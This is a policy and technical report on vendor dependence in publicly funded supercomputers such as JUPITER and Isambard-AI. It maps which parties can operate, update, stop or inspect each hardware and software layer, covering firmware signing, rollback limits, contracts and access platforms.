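# Vendor dependence in publicly funded shared computing: who can operate, update and shut down the machines

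## Shared public computers and what it means to control one

Shared compute means a large computer that governments fund, wholly or in part, for use by many outside users, including university groups, public agencies, start-ups and sometimes big companies. Older machines served physics, weather and climate simulation. Newer ones also train and run AI models, since both kinds of work need huge amounts of arithmetic that can run in parallel. Chips called accelerators, most often graphics processing units (GPUs), do this arithmetic, and a handful of vendors design nearly all of these chips.

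Much of the public money for shared computing in Europe passes through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body in Luxembourg with the European Commission, 38 states and three private members on its board. Its *AI Factories Update*, an undated set of slides, lists eight systems in operation with a total of 30,324 GPUs. According to the slides, EuroHPC has awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. A node hour is the use of one server for one hour. Britain has Isambard-AI, a machine for AI research in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GPUs that uses less than 5 megawatts, according to *Isambard-AI* (2024).

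Public money buys the hardware in shared computers, but not the code inside the accelerators, which the vendor writes and keeps changing for years after delivery. A government can therefore own a machine outright and still need someone else's cooperation to keep it running. How much cooperation it needs, and from whom, depends on the layer of the machine.

### How a job reaches a chip

JUPITER, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in western Germany, is Europe's fastest supercomputer and a convenient example. To use it, a research group or company first needs an allocation of computing time. EuroHPC offers several routes, including "playground", "fast lane" and "large scale" access for companies with AI projects, and regular or extreme-scale access for traditional simulation.

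Once the group has computing hours, a member logs in over SSH, an encrypted remote terminal. JUPITER has more than 20 login nodes, according to ParTec, one of the two companies that built the machine. The member then submits a job, a short script that specifies the program, the number of servers and a time limit. The scheduler queues the job until enough servers are free, then starts it.

On each server, the operating system launches the program. The program passes its heavy arithmetic to the driver, the driver sends data and instructions to the accelerator, and the accelerator's firmware directs the chip's circuits to carry them out. The servers exchange intermediate results over an internal network and write the output to shared storage. The scheduler then assigns the servers to the next job in the queue. Isambard-AI also offers notebooks and other web interfaces for people who know GPUs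 from the commercial cloud, but these still rely on the driver and firmware.

### The layers, from the building upwards

In rough order the layers are power and cooling, management controller, host operating system, driver, accelerator firmware, network, job scheduler and vendor services.

Control starts with power and cooling, because whoever operates the breakers and pumps can stop the whole machine, whatever the software does. JUPITER's accelerated part drew 15.8 megawatts in its benchmark run, according to *Highlights* (2026), TOP500's summary of its twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. Water cools the boards directly, entering at 36 degrees and leaving at over 40, warm enough to reuse, according to a JUPITER presentation at CERN, the particle physics laboratory.

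Each server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer with its own processor and firmware that keeps running while the server is off. Through it, an administrator in another building can switch the server on or off, read its temperature and load new firmware. It gives more control over the server than any other remote tool, and anyone who obtains the password has that control. Thousands of servers are too many to manage one at a time, so JUPITER's operators use a management stack that installs and manages all the hardware and software. ParTec describes the stack as a combination of its own program, one from its partner Eviden and components from Jülich. Two suppliers, not counting the accelerator vendor, therefore have code in the system the operators use to control the machine.

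The host operating system runs on the server's ordinary processor, starts programs and isolates users from one another. On these machines it is nearly always a version of Linux. JUPITER runs Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, according to slides for a workshop at ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre. Owners can choose between suppliers of Linux, and can switch if they have a dispute with one. TOP500 lists machines with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the same generation as JUPITER's, running Rocky Linux in Paderborn and AlmaLinux in Dresden.

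The next two layers offer far less choice. The driver is software on the host computer that programs need to use the accelerator. The operator installs it, but in practice the chip's vendor writes it, and it has to work with both the operating system above and the firmware below.

Firmware is low-level code that runs on a chip or circuit board, beneath the operating system. On an accelerator, it starts the chip, manages its power and memory, and monitors it for faults. Modern accelerators accept only firmware that carries a valid signature. The vendor creates the signature with a secret signing key that only it holds, and the chip checks the signature before running the code. Even an operator with physical access to the chip and a highly skilled programmer therefore cannot load a fix they have written themselves.

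The same sort of cryptography makes attestation possible. Attestation is a signed report from a chip that identifies the chip and the firmware it is running. An auditor can compare the report with a list of approved versions to confirm which firmware is present, but that firmware may still have a serious flaw. The vendor usually supplies the list.

The network joins the servers into one machine. JUPITER's has 867 switches and about 51,000 links, according to the ECMWF slides. Nvidia supplies the switches and network cards, which run their own firmware, as well as the accelerators. By Nvidia's own count, its networking is in 376 of the 500 systems on the June 2026 TOP500 list. A buyer who replaces Nvidia's accelerators with another vendor's may therefore still have Nvidia equipment in the network.

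The job scheduler determines whose work runs, where and when. JUPITER uses Slurm, an open-source program, with additions from ParTec. The operator sets the scheduling rules, so control of this layer is largely local.

Vendor services outside the building include download sites for updates, licence servers, monitoring that sends data about the machine's condition to the vendor, remote support sessions, and the depot with the spare parts. Some machines can run for months without any of these, but on others a program may fail to start because a licence server has not responded.

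### Four powers

The Next Web's *GPUaaS is reinforcing the illusion of European AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that renting GPUs by the hour widens access to computing and leaves control where it was. A public owner is better placed than a renter, having a building, a machine and usually a contract with the people who run it. But "control" is too coarse a word for what it has. It helps to split it into four powers:

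- To operate is to run the machine from day to day: admit users, order the queue, restart servers, keep jobs moving.
- To update is to change the code on any layer. It includes the power to refuse a change, postpone it or reverse it.
- To stop is to halt the machine or part of it, whether with a breaker, with a command or by withholding something it needs. Slowing it to the point of uselessness counts too.
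- To inspect is to find out what the machine is running and what data leaves it, without having to take the word of the party under inspection.

Different parties can hold the powers to operate, update and shut down the same machine. For example, a university centre might have a hundred GPU servers with a firmware fault that makes chips drop out under heavy load. The centre's staff can see the failures in the logs and take the affected servers out of the queue. They can also shut down all hundred remotely or, if that fails, cut the power at the breaker. But they cannot repair the firmware, because only the vendor has the source code and the signing key.

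The vendor can write the repair, but cannot install it or switch off any servers if the centre does not allow remote connections. The ministry that paid for everything can do none of this directly, but it can instruct the centre to act if the grant agreement gives it that power. The ministry's auditor can use attestation to confirm that every chip now runs the new version, but will struggle to tell what else the vendor changed in it.

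So the centre operates and stops the machine, but updating it requires two parties to act together. Of the four powers, only stopping comes more or less automatically with possession of the building. The others require passwords, keys, source code or trained people, and an owner that has not asked for these in advance may not have them.

### Three kinds of dependence

When a vendor holds some power, it matters why, because a measure that works against one kind of dependence can be useless against another.

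First, the vendor can act on the machine remotely, through a support connection, an automatic update or a licence check. This includes remote disablement, which means stopping or degrading hardware from afar without the operator's consent. The dispute over whether accelerators contain a hidden "kill switch" concerns this kind of control. The remedies are mostly technical, and the operator can apply most of them without the vendor's cooperation, though doing so may affect the warranty. Staff can block outgoing connections, open support sessions only on request, and disconnect the machine for a week to see what breaks.

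A different problem arises when only the vendor can supply something the machine needs, such as signed firmware, a driver for the next version of Linux, a replacement board or an engineer who understands the cooling loop. Even without any hostile act, the vendor may lose interest, go bankrupt or retire the product, and the machine then decays. A firewall does not prevent this, and isolating the machine completely can make things worse because security fixes then arrive late and by hand. The remedies are commercial, and most have to be in place before the purchase: spare parts on site, a guaranteed support period, escrow (a deposit of source code, keys or documents with a third party, for release on agreed conditions), and applications that can move to another make of chip. Brookings (2026) recommends much the same for national AI policy: map dependencies layer by layer, diversify suppliers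 and build portability into procurement. A centre cannot quickly swap the accelerators in half of JUPITER, so a second supplier mostly helps across several machines or at the next purchase.

Finally, a government can direct a vendor by forbidding exports, imposing sanctions or demanding data, and the vendor has to obey even if it wants to keep serving its customer. In *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the European Parliament, Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte (2025) treat this as a separate category called jurisdictional dependence. Their example is Microsoft's suspension of services to users under US sanctions. They also point out that the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, still reaches data stored in Europe if an American company holds it.

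The study covers software and cloud services, and not all of it applies to a supercomputer in a public facility. Where the owner's staff hold the users' data, the CLOUD Act applies to less data, mainly the logs and system health reports that the vendor collects. Sanctions and export controls still apply fully, because firmware, parts and engineers' time all come from a company that must obey them.

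A contract is weak protection against a government order to disable a machine, because a vendor cannot promise to break the law of its own country. The remaining protections are choosing suppliers under different governments, seeking assurances between states, and being able to run the machine for a long time without any vendor. Such an order has to work through something the vendor can already do, whether that is reaching the machine remotely or withholding a supply. An owner that has reduced the vendor's remote access and its own reliance on the vendor's supplies has therefore also reduced what the order can achieve.

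Vendors now sell products meant to address these worries, but a product can remove one kind of dependence and leave another. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI and found that they can increase domestic control over computing infrastructure and data, but often "reconfigure" dependence. For example, running a system on the customer's premises with no outside connection prevents the vendor from acting on it remotely, but the customer still needs the vendor's firmware.

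### How few vendors there are

Three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Intel, make almost all the accelerators in large public machines outside China. In the November 2026 TOP500, 293 systems have accelerators, and 110 of them use Nvidia's Hopper chips alone (Günsch, *445.000 im Durchschnitt*). Nvidia's lead is smaller when measured by computing power. A year earlier, The Next Platform (2025) put Nvidia at 51.3 per cent of accelerated performance, AMD at 37.8 and Intel at 10.9, with a fraction of a per cent for everyone else.

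The TOP500 also includes private machines, such as those of Microsoft and the oil company Eni, and Morgan (2026) complains in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing* that cloud and telecoms systems distort the list. Excluding those systems, Morgan puts AMD and Nvidia about level among new scientific machines. EuroHPC's inventory is the better guide to public purchases in Europe. Every GPU in its systems already in operation comes from Nvidia or AMD, and all 27,104 GPUs that the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking listed as on the way were Nvidia's.

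Two public machines in the world's top ten use no accelerators. Fugaku in Japan runs on Fujitsu processors. LineShine in Shenzhen, the fastest of the ten, runs on a processor that, according to Morgan, the centre designed with Huawei. Few other public owners have access to a chip designer.

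## Find out who owns, hosts, runs and maintains the machine

The first job for a funder, operator or auditor is to write down who has the power to operate, update, stop or inspect a particular machine. A spreadsheet will do, with a column for each of these powers and a row for each layer, from electricity and cooling up to the vendor's outside services. It has to cover a named facility, because machines bought under the same programme can have different owners and contracts.

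Four questions help to fill in each row:

- Whose key? Passwords and signing keys count, and so do the physical keys to the room with the breakers.
- Whose server? Commands, licences and updates all come from a computer somewhere, and somebody runs it.
- Whose staff? Record who employs the person typing the commands, which may not be the institution whose name is on the building.
- Whose law? Every company in the register answers to at least one government, and a subsidiary may in practice answer to its parent's government too.

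The manufacturer that signs the management controllers' firmware, for example, belongs in the "update" column. If its engineers also have a password to the controllers, it belongs under "operate" and "stop" too, even if they seldom use it.

Each entry needs a date and some evidence. A contract is evidence of what a party is allowed to do, but a demonstration is better evidence of what it can do. For example, the operator could be asked to shut down a rack with no vendor staff in the room. An entry with neither kind of evidence should be marked "unknown" until someone finds out, because otherwise the owner may learn the answer in an emergency.

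### JUPITER's owner and its host

Public documents are enough to fill in much of the register for JUPITER. EuroHPC JU's *Procurement contract for JUPITER, the first European exascale supercomputer, is signed* (2023) gives a budget of €273 million for buying, installing and maintaining the machine. EuroHPC pays half, and the German research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia pay a quarter each. EuroHPC owns the machine outright, so the two German funders have no share of the ownership although they pay half the budget.

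Slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre (2025) list EuroHPC and both ministries as JUPITER's buyers. The official award notice, EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, Delivery, Installation and Hardware and Software Maintenance of JUPITER Exascale Supercomputer* (2023), names only EuroHPC as the contracting authority. The notice is the better source for the register because only the buyer named in the contract can enforce its maintenance terms.

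EuroHPC owns the machine but does not run it. Regulation 2021/1173 (EUR-Lex) requires EuroHPC to entrust each supercomputer to a "hosting entity" and to conclude a hosting agreement before it starts the purchase. JUPITER's host is Forschungszentrum Jülich, the research centre to which the supercomputing centre belongs. The two sides had signed by mid-December 2022, according to the European Commission's *Hosting agreement signed for Europe's first exascale Supercomputer* (2022). The call for tenders followed in January 2023 and the supply contract in September. EuroHPC and Jülich therefore agreed on their roles before they knew who the supplier would be, so the original agreement could hardly settle which of the supplier's engineers would get which passwords.

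The best public guide to what such an agreement contains is EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2022), a template for smaller machines. EuroHPC only part-owns those machines and pays up to 35 per cent of their cost, so JUPITER's signed agreement may differ, and an auditor should ask for it. The newer AI-optimised supercomputers are easier to check because EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024) requires the board's prior approval for any departure from the model agreement. An auditor can ask for the model and the list of approved departures.

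Under the template, the host operates and secures the machine on EuroHPC's behalf, supervises delivery, installation and maintenance, and is the vendor's single point of contact for technical work. But the supply contract, which includes maintenance, is between EuroHPC and the vendor. If an update breaks something, the host's staff, who talk to the vendor every week, will notice, while EuroHPC, in Luxembourg, relies on the host's reports. The template also frees the host from liability for faults it did not cause and for misuse by the vendor's maintenance staff. That is fair to the host, but it leaves EuroHPC as the only party with a contractual claim against the vendor, and EuroHPC needs the host's logs to prove that claim.

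The inspection rights have a similar gap. EuroHPC can audit the host and visit the site with seven days' notice, and the Commission, the EU's anti-fraud office and the Court of Auditors can also carry out checks. These rights apply to the host. The vendor is not a party to the hosting agreement, so a right to examine its code, logs or support procedures would have to come from the supply contract.

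The template applies EU law first and then the law of the host's country, and sends disputes to the EU's General Court. This clause governs the relationship between owner and host, but doesn't affect what the US government can order Nvidia to do. JUPITER still gets its accelerator firmware from Nvidia, so being in Germany and having a European owner don't put it fully under European control, although people often conclude that they do.

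Ownership can also change during the machine's life. One version of the clause in Law Insider's *End of the operations of the EuroHPC supercomputer Clause Samples*, a collection of contract wording, allows EuroHPC to transfer the machine to the host, sell it or scrap it from five years after acceptance. If EuroHPC scraps the machine, the vendor dismantles it. For mid-range machines, EuroHPC's share passes to the host once the machine has fully depreciated, which also takes five years. In either case, the host could own a supercomputer whose maintenance contract is in someone else's name. The register should therefore show when ownership may change and whether the maintenance contract moves with it.

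### The suppliers behind the supplier

The award notice names two contractors, Bull GmbH of Cologne and ParTec AG of Munich. EuroHPC's press release refers to Bull GmbH as Eviden, which was then the supercomputing business of the French group Atos, while TOP500's *JUPITER Booster* lists the manufacturer as Bull. The register needs both the legal name and the brand, because Bull GmbH must maintain the machine for EuroHPC and the sale of Eviden affects which parent company backs it.

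The contract covers hardware and software maintenance, but the notice does not give response times, the length of support or the terms for remote access. It lists the weights EuroHPC used to compare the bids: 50 for technical design, 50 for total cost of ownership, 16 for European added value and 12 for quality of services. The machine's expected life is also uncertain, as the notice refers to a planned five years, whereas ParTec (2023) put the cost of the system and its operation at €500 million over an expected six. If maintenance covers only five years, somebody will have to pay for the sixth year or run the machine without support.

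The notice also has an empty subcontracting section. A register based on the notice alone would show two European suppliers but omit most of the companies whose code runs on the machine, including Nvidia, Red Hat, and Red Hat's owner IBM, which also supplies the fast storage. Some of these companies may be subcontractors in the legal sense and others ordinary suppliers to Eviden. The register should list them all, because a machine can depend on a company that the owner has no contract with.

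Documents can also give conflicting descriptions of the equipment. ParTec describes the fast storage as 40 IBM units of one model, while slides from the Jülich Supercomputing Centre list 20 units of another. Both give a usable capacity of 21 petabytes. Designs often change between contract and delivery, so entries should come from the labels on the equipment. ParTec also says the larger disk store and the tape archive are separate purchases, which means separate contracts and perhaps separate support periods.

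Eviden (2025) states that it designed, built and delivered the modular data centre that houses JUPITER. Jülich has the breakers and pumps, but it may need Eviden for spare parts or changes to the control software.

Job adverts are a good source on staffing. EuroHPC's press release correctly names the Jülich centre as JUPITER's operator, but ParTec's advert *HPC System Engineer* is for someone to "maintain and support the operation" of the machine there, including first-level support for its setup, configuration and administration. First-level support staff are the first to deal with a problem. ParTec's engineers probably have some privileged access, since it is hard to configure a supercomputer without it, but how much they have is unclear from the advert.

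### The register, filled in

The table below combines these findings. "Jülich" under "Stop" is an inference from the fact that Jülich has the building and hosts the machine, and "probably" marks a weaker inference.

| Layer | Supplier and home country | Operate | Update | Stop | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Eviden (France) | Jülich | Unknown | Jülich | Jülich; EuroHPC, if the template's visiting rights apply |
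| Management controllers | Eviden servers (France); firmware author unknown | Jülich, probably ParTec | Unknown | Jülich; other password holders unknown | Unknown |
| Management software and scheduler | Eviden, ParTec (Germany), Jülich, open-source projects | Jülich, with ParTec's support | Probably each author for its own part | Jülich; ParTec unknown | Jülich for open-source parts; the rest unknown |
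| Operating system | Red Hat (US) | Jülich | Red Hat writes updates; Jülich probably installs them | Jülich | Jülich, since most of the code is open |
| Driver and accelerator firmware | Nvidia (US) | Jülich | Nvidia writes and signs; installer unknown | Jülich; any remote route for Nvidia unknown | Unknown |
| Network | Nvidia (US) | Jülich | Nvidia writes; installer unknown | Jülich; any remote route for Nvidia unknown | Unknown |
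| Fast storage | IBM (US) | Jülich | IBM writes; installer unknown | Jülich; any remote route for IBM unknown | Unknown |
| Vendor services | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Jülich appears in seven of the eight rows under both "Operate" and "Stop"; the exception is vendor services. Updates depend heavily on American companies, and the "Inspect" column is mostly blank. This is a respectable position for a public owner, but Jülich is one of Europe's most experienced centres and wrote part of the management software itself. A smaller host that bought a finished system could appear in far fewer cells.

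Many of the unknowns are probably known to someone at Jülich or EuroHPC. An auditor could clear up most of them with a short letter asking:

- who holds administrator passwords for the management controllers, listed by employer;
- who installs firmware on the accelerators, switches and storage, and who approves it first;
- which outside addresses the machine contacts in a normal month, and what stops working if it cannot reach them;
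- which subcontractors and suppliers have staff on site or remote accounts;
- when each maintenance contract ends, and whether the host could take it over.

The answers to the first and fourth questions would help an attacker, so the full register should be confidential. A public version can leave out the names and still show which cells the owner has filled in.

### Bristol and the American partnerships

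Isambard-AI involves fewer parties. The British government paid for it, the University of Bristol hosts and operates it, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) supplied it. Nvidia made the GPUs, but HPE makes the network, which Nvidia supplies at Jülich. The staff who notice a fault work for the university, which can enforce the maintenance terms itself if it also signed the supply contract.

The funder may have the weaker position here. Research grants often leave equipment with the university, subject to conditions. A ministry that expects to order a shutdown, or to redirect capacity in a crisis, should check that the grant terms allow it. The register also needs an entry for HPE's own suppliers, for the same reason as at Jülich. HPE cannot sign Nvidia's firmware, even if it promises to respond within hours.

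In the United States, vendors sometimes provide the capacity themselves. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, gives researchers time on federal machines and on computing contributed by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. For the contributed computing, the government helps choose the projects, but the company or its cloud provider has the hardware and staff and controls access. The register for such a service therefore lists a company for almost every role. This may be a good bargain for the public, which pays little and doesn't bear the risk of the chips becoming outdated. But if a company ends its contribution, the government has nowhere to run the projects approved for those machines.

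The Energy Department's vendor partnerships are somewhere in between. Under the arrangement with AMD announced in October 2025, the department houses the machines, the companies supply the hardware and capital, and both sides share the computing time. This is close to the reverse of JUPITER, because the companies may own the machines while the government controls the building and the power. The department could cut the power at any time, but that would interrupt its partner's jobs as well as its own, so the contract has to specify when it may do so.

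### When a platform decides who gets in

Control over a machine can also shift when users reach it through someone else's platform, even if its owner, location and maintenance contract stay the same.

*Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026), a study for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, describes how Nvidia might gain this kind of power over European computing. It covers 19 European AI cloud providers, mainly "neoclouds", private companies that rent out GPUs. About 78 per cent had strategic partnerships with Nvidia, which gave them preferential access to chips and in some cases investment. In May 2025 Nvidia launched DGX Cloud Lepton, a single interface to GPUs pooled from many providers. In *NVIDIA GTC in Paris Brings a Boost to the Burgeoning European Neocloud*, ABI Research listed Mistral AI, Nscale and Fluidstack among the European contributors and expected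 the product to develop into a marketplace across many clouds.

Before joining such a platform, a provider finds its own customers, sets its prices and decides whose jobs run first. After it joins, developers can log in to Nvidia's interface to choose capacity, and the provider supplies the GPUs. The provider still owns the chips and its staff still replace broken ones, but developers have less reason to care which provider they use. Providers therefore compete on price and earn less from the better-paid services they might have built on top. Saari and Wu call this a "commodity trap".

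In the register's terms, part of the power to operate has moved to the platform, which now admits users and decides where their work goes. The platform also gains an indirect power to stop the machine. It can send users elsewhere, though it cannot cut the electricity, and a neocloud that borrowed money to buy its GPUs needs to keep them busy nearly all the time. The provider may also lose some ability to inspect if it sees only a platform account with many unnamed users behind it.

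The study's findings apply less to public machines than its broad conclusions about European sovereignty suggest, because its evidence concerns private companies with loans to repay. EuroHPC and German ministries fund JUPITER, and its users come through public allocation, so an outside platform has little commercial leverage over it. The 78 per cent figure counts partnerships of all kinds, and a company can buy Nvidia's chips on good terms without handing over its customers. The study's argument from incentives is plausible, but the study does not document any provider losing control of its own queue.

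Saari and Wu also draw too sharp a line between public training and private inference, the everyday running of a finished model. They accuse European policy of "handover blindness" because models trained on public supercomputers then go to American clouds for inference. But JUPITER's AI Factory, the service centre around the machine, has a module for inference called JARVIS, according to JARA's *Europe's AI Booster*. One module does not amount to a European alternative to Amazon or Microsoft, and how far public machines may serve commercial inference is still under discussion.

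The mechanism could still apply to a public machine through ordinary paperwork. Under EuroHPC's hosting template, the Governing Board sets the access rules for the EU's share of computing time and the host applies them. One clause lets the two parties agree to have a third party apply them instead. This could be a sensible way for sites to share an access portal, but it could also bring in a vendor's platform without changing the machine's owner, host or supply contract.

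EuroHPC already offers centralised access to its machines through a common portal. Saari and Wu also favour a central platform to pool European demand and supply, but they object to who would run it. A publicly run pool would be hard to build, though. *The AI Gigafactory*, published in Internet Policy Review, points to technical obstacles and to competition from incumbents such as Nvidia that already do similar work.

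The register therefore needs another row for the access platform. It should record who runs the login page, who keeps the user accounts, who can change the order of the queue and which country's law applies to the platform company. Another useful test is whether the host can admit a user and start a job with the platform switched off. If so, the host could do without the platform. Otherwise, the platform's owner belongs in the "operate" column and probably in the "stop" column too.

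## Check who can change the firmware and drivers

JUPITER's register has a single row for "driver and accelerator firmware", with Nvidia in the "update" column. That row covers some code the host could rewrite, some it can only accept or refuse, and some it cannot control at all. These differences come mostly from how an accelerator starts up.

### How an accelerator starts

Anyone can check the vendor's signature using the public key that matches its secret signing key. Before a chip leaves the factory, its maker fixes in it a small program in read-only memory and a reference for checking the public key. The reference is usually a hash, a short fingerprint of the key. Caliptra, an open security design for chips published by the industry group CHIPS Alliance, sets aside 384 bits of fuses for it. Each fuse is a bit that the maker can burn once and nobody can restore.

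Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes what happens next on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation in JUPITER, and on their successor, Blackwell:

1. Power reaches the GPU. A small security processor inside it, the FSP, starts from read-only memory without waiting for the server's own processor.
2. The server's operating system loads the driver, which waits for the FSP to finish starting.
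3. The driver sends the FSP a message giving the location of a firmware file in the server's memory, with a hash of the file, a public key and a signature.
4. The FSP checks the signature, and starts the firmware only if the check succeeds.
5. This first piece of firmware checks and loads the main one, which runs on another small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP).
6. The FSP reports success, and the driver can start using the chip.

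This is secure boot. The public key in step 3 arrives in the same message as the firmware, so a forger could send a false file with a matching key and signature. The chip must therefore check the key against a reference it already holds, presumably from the factory as in Caliptra. The documentation doesn't describe this part.

The previous generation, Ampere, needs more stages but follows the same principle. According to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* in the Linux kernel documentation, the hardware checks the most privileged firmware, which then checks and loads the rest. The server's processor can deliver this first firmware but cannot set up the GPU's protected memory. An administrator with full rights over the server therefore has fewer rights inside the GPU than Nvidia's firmware.

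Some firmware is stored in memory on the accelerator board and stays the same until someone installs a new version. This includes the VBIOS, which holds start-up code and settings. The main GSP firmware comes with the driver package and loads from the server's disk at each start. Updating the driver therefore usually changes this firmware too, so a change log that lists only "driver update" is incomplete.

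The FSP also stores settings that people can change without updating the firmware. These include memory error correction, the links between GPUs, and confidential computing, a mode that shields a user's data from the machine's administrators. Some of these settings survive a restart. The register should list who can change them, because a wrong setting can slow a machine or weaken its security while every firmware version still looks correct.

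### Refusing an update, and going back

The owner can refuse an update but cannot write one. Refusing is easy on Nvidia's own servers because the firmware doesn't download automatically. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the DGX B200, a server with eight Blackwell GPUs, tells operators to download it manually from a support portal. They also have to update the whole GPU tray together, so they cannot install a GPU fix without the new firmware for the parts around it.

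Breaking the signature check is possible in principle. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack that disturbs the chip's voltage during the check, so that firmware without a valid signature passes. A laboratory might do this to one chip, but no public owner should plan to maintain thousands of accelerators this way.

Going back to an older version is harder than refusing a new one. Old firmware with a known security hole still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit the hole. Rollback protection prevents this by giving each release a security version number and storing a minimum in the chip. If the minimum is 5, the chip rejects a release numbered 4, even though the vendor signed it. According to Nvidia's *Rollback Protection*, the minimum on Nvidia's small Jetson computers is typically stored in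 fuses, so nobody can lower it.

If an update burns the fuses that set a chip's minimum firmware version, the operator cannot return to earlier firmware after installing it. On its chips for cars, Nvidia burns its own version fuses on the production line, and software cannot change them. Chips already in use then keep their old minimum, but a replacement that arrives two years later may reject the firmware that the rest of the machine runs. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs may not work in either of these ways, so an operator should ask before relying on old firmware for new spare parts.

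The evidence for data-centre equipment is mixed:

- The Nvidia update guide for the DGX B200 has a chapter on forcing a downgrade. The operator sets a flag on the management controller, installs the older package and clears the flag.
- From bundle 26.07.1, that method fails for one component of the same server, the retimer, which refreshes signals between boards. Nvidia calls this a design limitation. Nvidia's *Known Issues* for the H100 and H200 servers has the same restriction from bundle 26.07.2.
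- For Hopper systems that use confidential computing, Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out going back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, without giving a reason.
- Nvidia's *Networking ConnectX-8 Firmware Release Notes* set a similar floor, release 40.45.1020, for a network card.
- AMD's tool for its MI200 accelerators can "update or rollback" firmware to a chosen version, according to AMD (2025).

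"Not supported" may mean that the chip will reject the old version, or only that the vendor won't help if something goes wrong. The retimer restriction is harmless for now, because the old and new bundles contain the same retimer firmware. But the vendor introduced it in a routine release, and an operator who hadn't read the release notes would have discovered it halfway through a rollback.

Refusing updates for a long time can make later ones harder to install. A B200 with very old VBIOS, for example, needs an intermediate version before the newest one. Operators should therefore download and keep every release, including those they decide not to install, and try each new one on a single server before installing it on the rest. They should also ask the vendor in writing whether a release raises the minimum version on any component.

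### What is open at Nvidia and AMD

Both companies describe much of their software as open, and their Linux kernel drivers are open. They differ in how open the layer above the driver is.

| Component | Nvidia | AMD | What the owner can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up code inside the chip | Closed, fixed at manufacture | Closed, fixed at manufacture | Nothing |
| Firmware stored on the board | Closed and signed | Closed and signed | Install or refuse a release |
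| Firmware loaded at start | Closed and signed; the main part runs on the GSP | Closed and signed; separate files for security, power, data movement and other jobs | Choose among releases that match the driver |
| Kernel driver | Open source | Open source | Read, repair and rebuild it |
| Libraries that programs use | CUDA, largely closed | ROCm, open source | Keep an old version; with AMD, also repair it |

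Nvidia used to ship only closed kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside Linux. It now publishes the source code of an open version with every driver release, under licences that allow anyone to change it. The closed version still works on Hopper and some earlier chips, but Nvidia supports Blackwell and later chips only with the open version. A centre can rebuild the open modules for a new Linux release, or add a workaround for a fault, without asking Nvidia.

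This freedom extends little beyond the modules, either above or below them. Above them, the closed parts of the driver are identical whichever set of modules the operator installs, and their version must match the modules' version. CUDA, the software through which most AI programs use Nvidia's chips, depends on these closed parts. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, somebody asked whether more would follow, and someone replied that there were no known plans to publish other parts of the driver.

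The GSP firmware sits below the modules. In *Open Source?*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, cypherpunks2 (2025) argues that Nvidia could open the modules because it had moved low-level control of the chip into this closed firmware. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Nvidia's installation guide is consistent with the claim. It describes running the closed modules with the GSP firmware switched off, but lists no such option for the open ones.

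AMD's kernel driver is open, and so is ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, which AMD released as open source in 2016. A centre with good programmers can find a fault in an AMD mathematics library, repair it and run the repaired version the same day. With a closed CUDA library, it can only report the fault and wait for a fix. However, many programs would need work to move from CUDA to ROCm.

AMD's open code does not include the firmware. Phoronix's *AMD GFX9.4.4 CDNA Firmware Published, More GFX950 Changes Point To Being MI350* reported that AMD released the firmware for one of its Instinct data-centre chips as finished binary files, including the firmware for the security processor. In early 2024, Tiny Corp, a small American company that builds AI computers, blamed failures in its AMD gaming cards on the firmware that schedules work on the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Tiny Corp is 70% confident that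 AMD will make at least some* pointed out that open firmware would have let the company repair the faults itself. The open ROCm code that runs above the firmware did not help. AMD responded with a 54-page description of the scheduler firmware, according to Phoronix's *AMD Publishes Micro Engine Scheduler "MES" Firmware Documentation*. This can help programmers avoid faults, but they would need the source code and a signature to repair them.

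### What happened to Nouveau

Nouveau is a community driver for Nvidia GPUs, written largely without the company's help. On older chips the firmware needed no signature, so Nouveau's developers could write replacements for it. In 2014 Nvidia began to require signatures on more of the firmware, which prevented the developers from running their own versions of it, even though they knew what the hardware needed and had the skill to write it. Nvidia later released some signed files, but not the ones Nouveau needed to control power and clock speeds, so many of these chips stayed at their low startup speed under Nouveau.

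The situation improved when Nvidia let others distribute its GSP firmware, because that firmware manages clock speeds itself. Nouveau can use it on newer chips. Developers, including Nvidia engineers, are also writing Nova, an open driver designed around the GSP. One of the Nvidia engineers added the description of the FSP to the Linux kernel in June 2026.

In 2026 the open drivers are much better than they were a decade ago, but they still depend just as much on Nvidia's signed firmware. They also can't yet replace Nvidia's driver at a public computing centre, because CUDA requires Nvidia's own kernel modules. Their main value to an owner is as insurance, because people outside Nvidia now understand how to start the chips.

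### From a firmware flaw to a patched server

In the earlier example, a university centre has a firmware fault in its hundred GPU servers. If the GPUs are Nvidia H100s, this is who can do each step from discovery to repair.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| Notice the failures and find a program that triggers them | The centre or its users |
| Take affected servers out of the queue, or limit the load on them | The centre |
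| Find the cause in the firmware's source code | Nvidia, with logs from the centre |
| Write and sign a repair | Nvidia |
| Package the repair for this model of server | Nvidia for its own servers; otherwise usually the server's maker |
| Download the package and try it on one server | The centre |
| Install it on the other servers | Anyone with the management controllers' passwords |
| Cut and restore the power so that the new firmware starts | The centre |
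| Check the version and return the servers to the queue | The centre |

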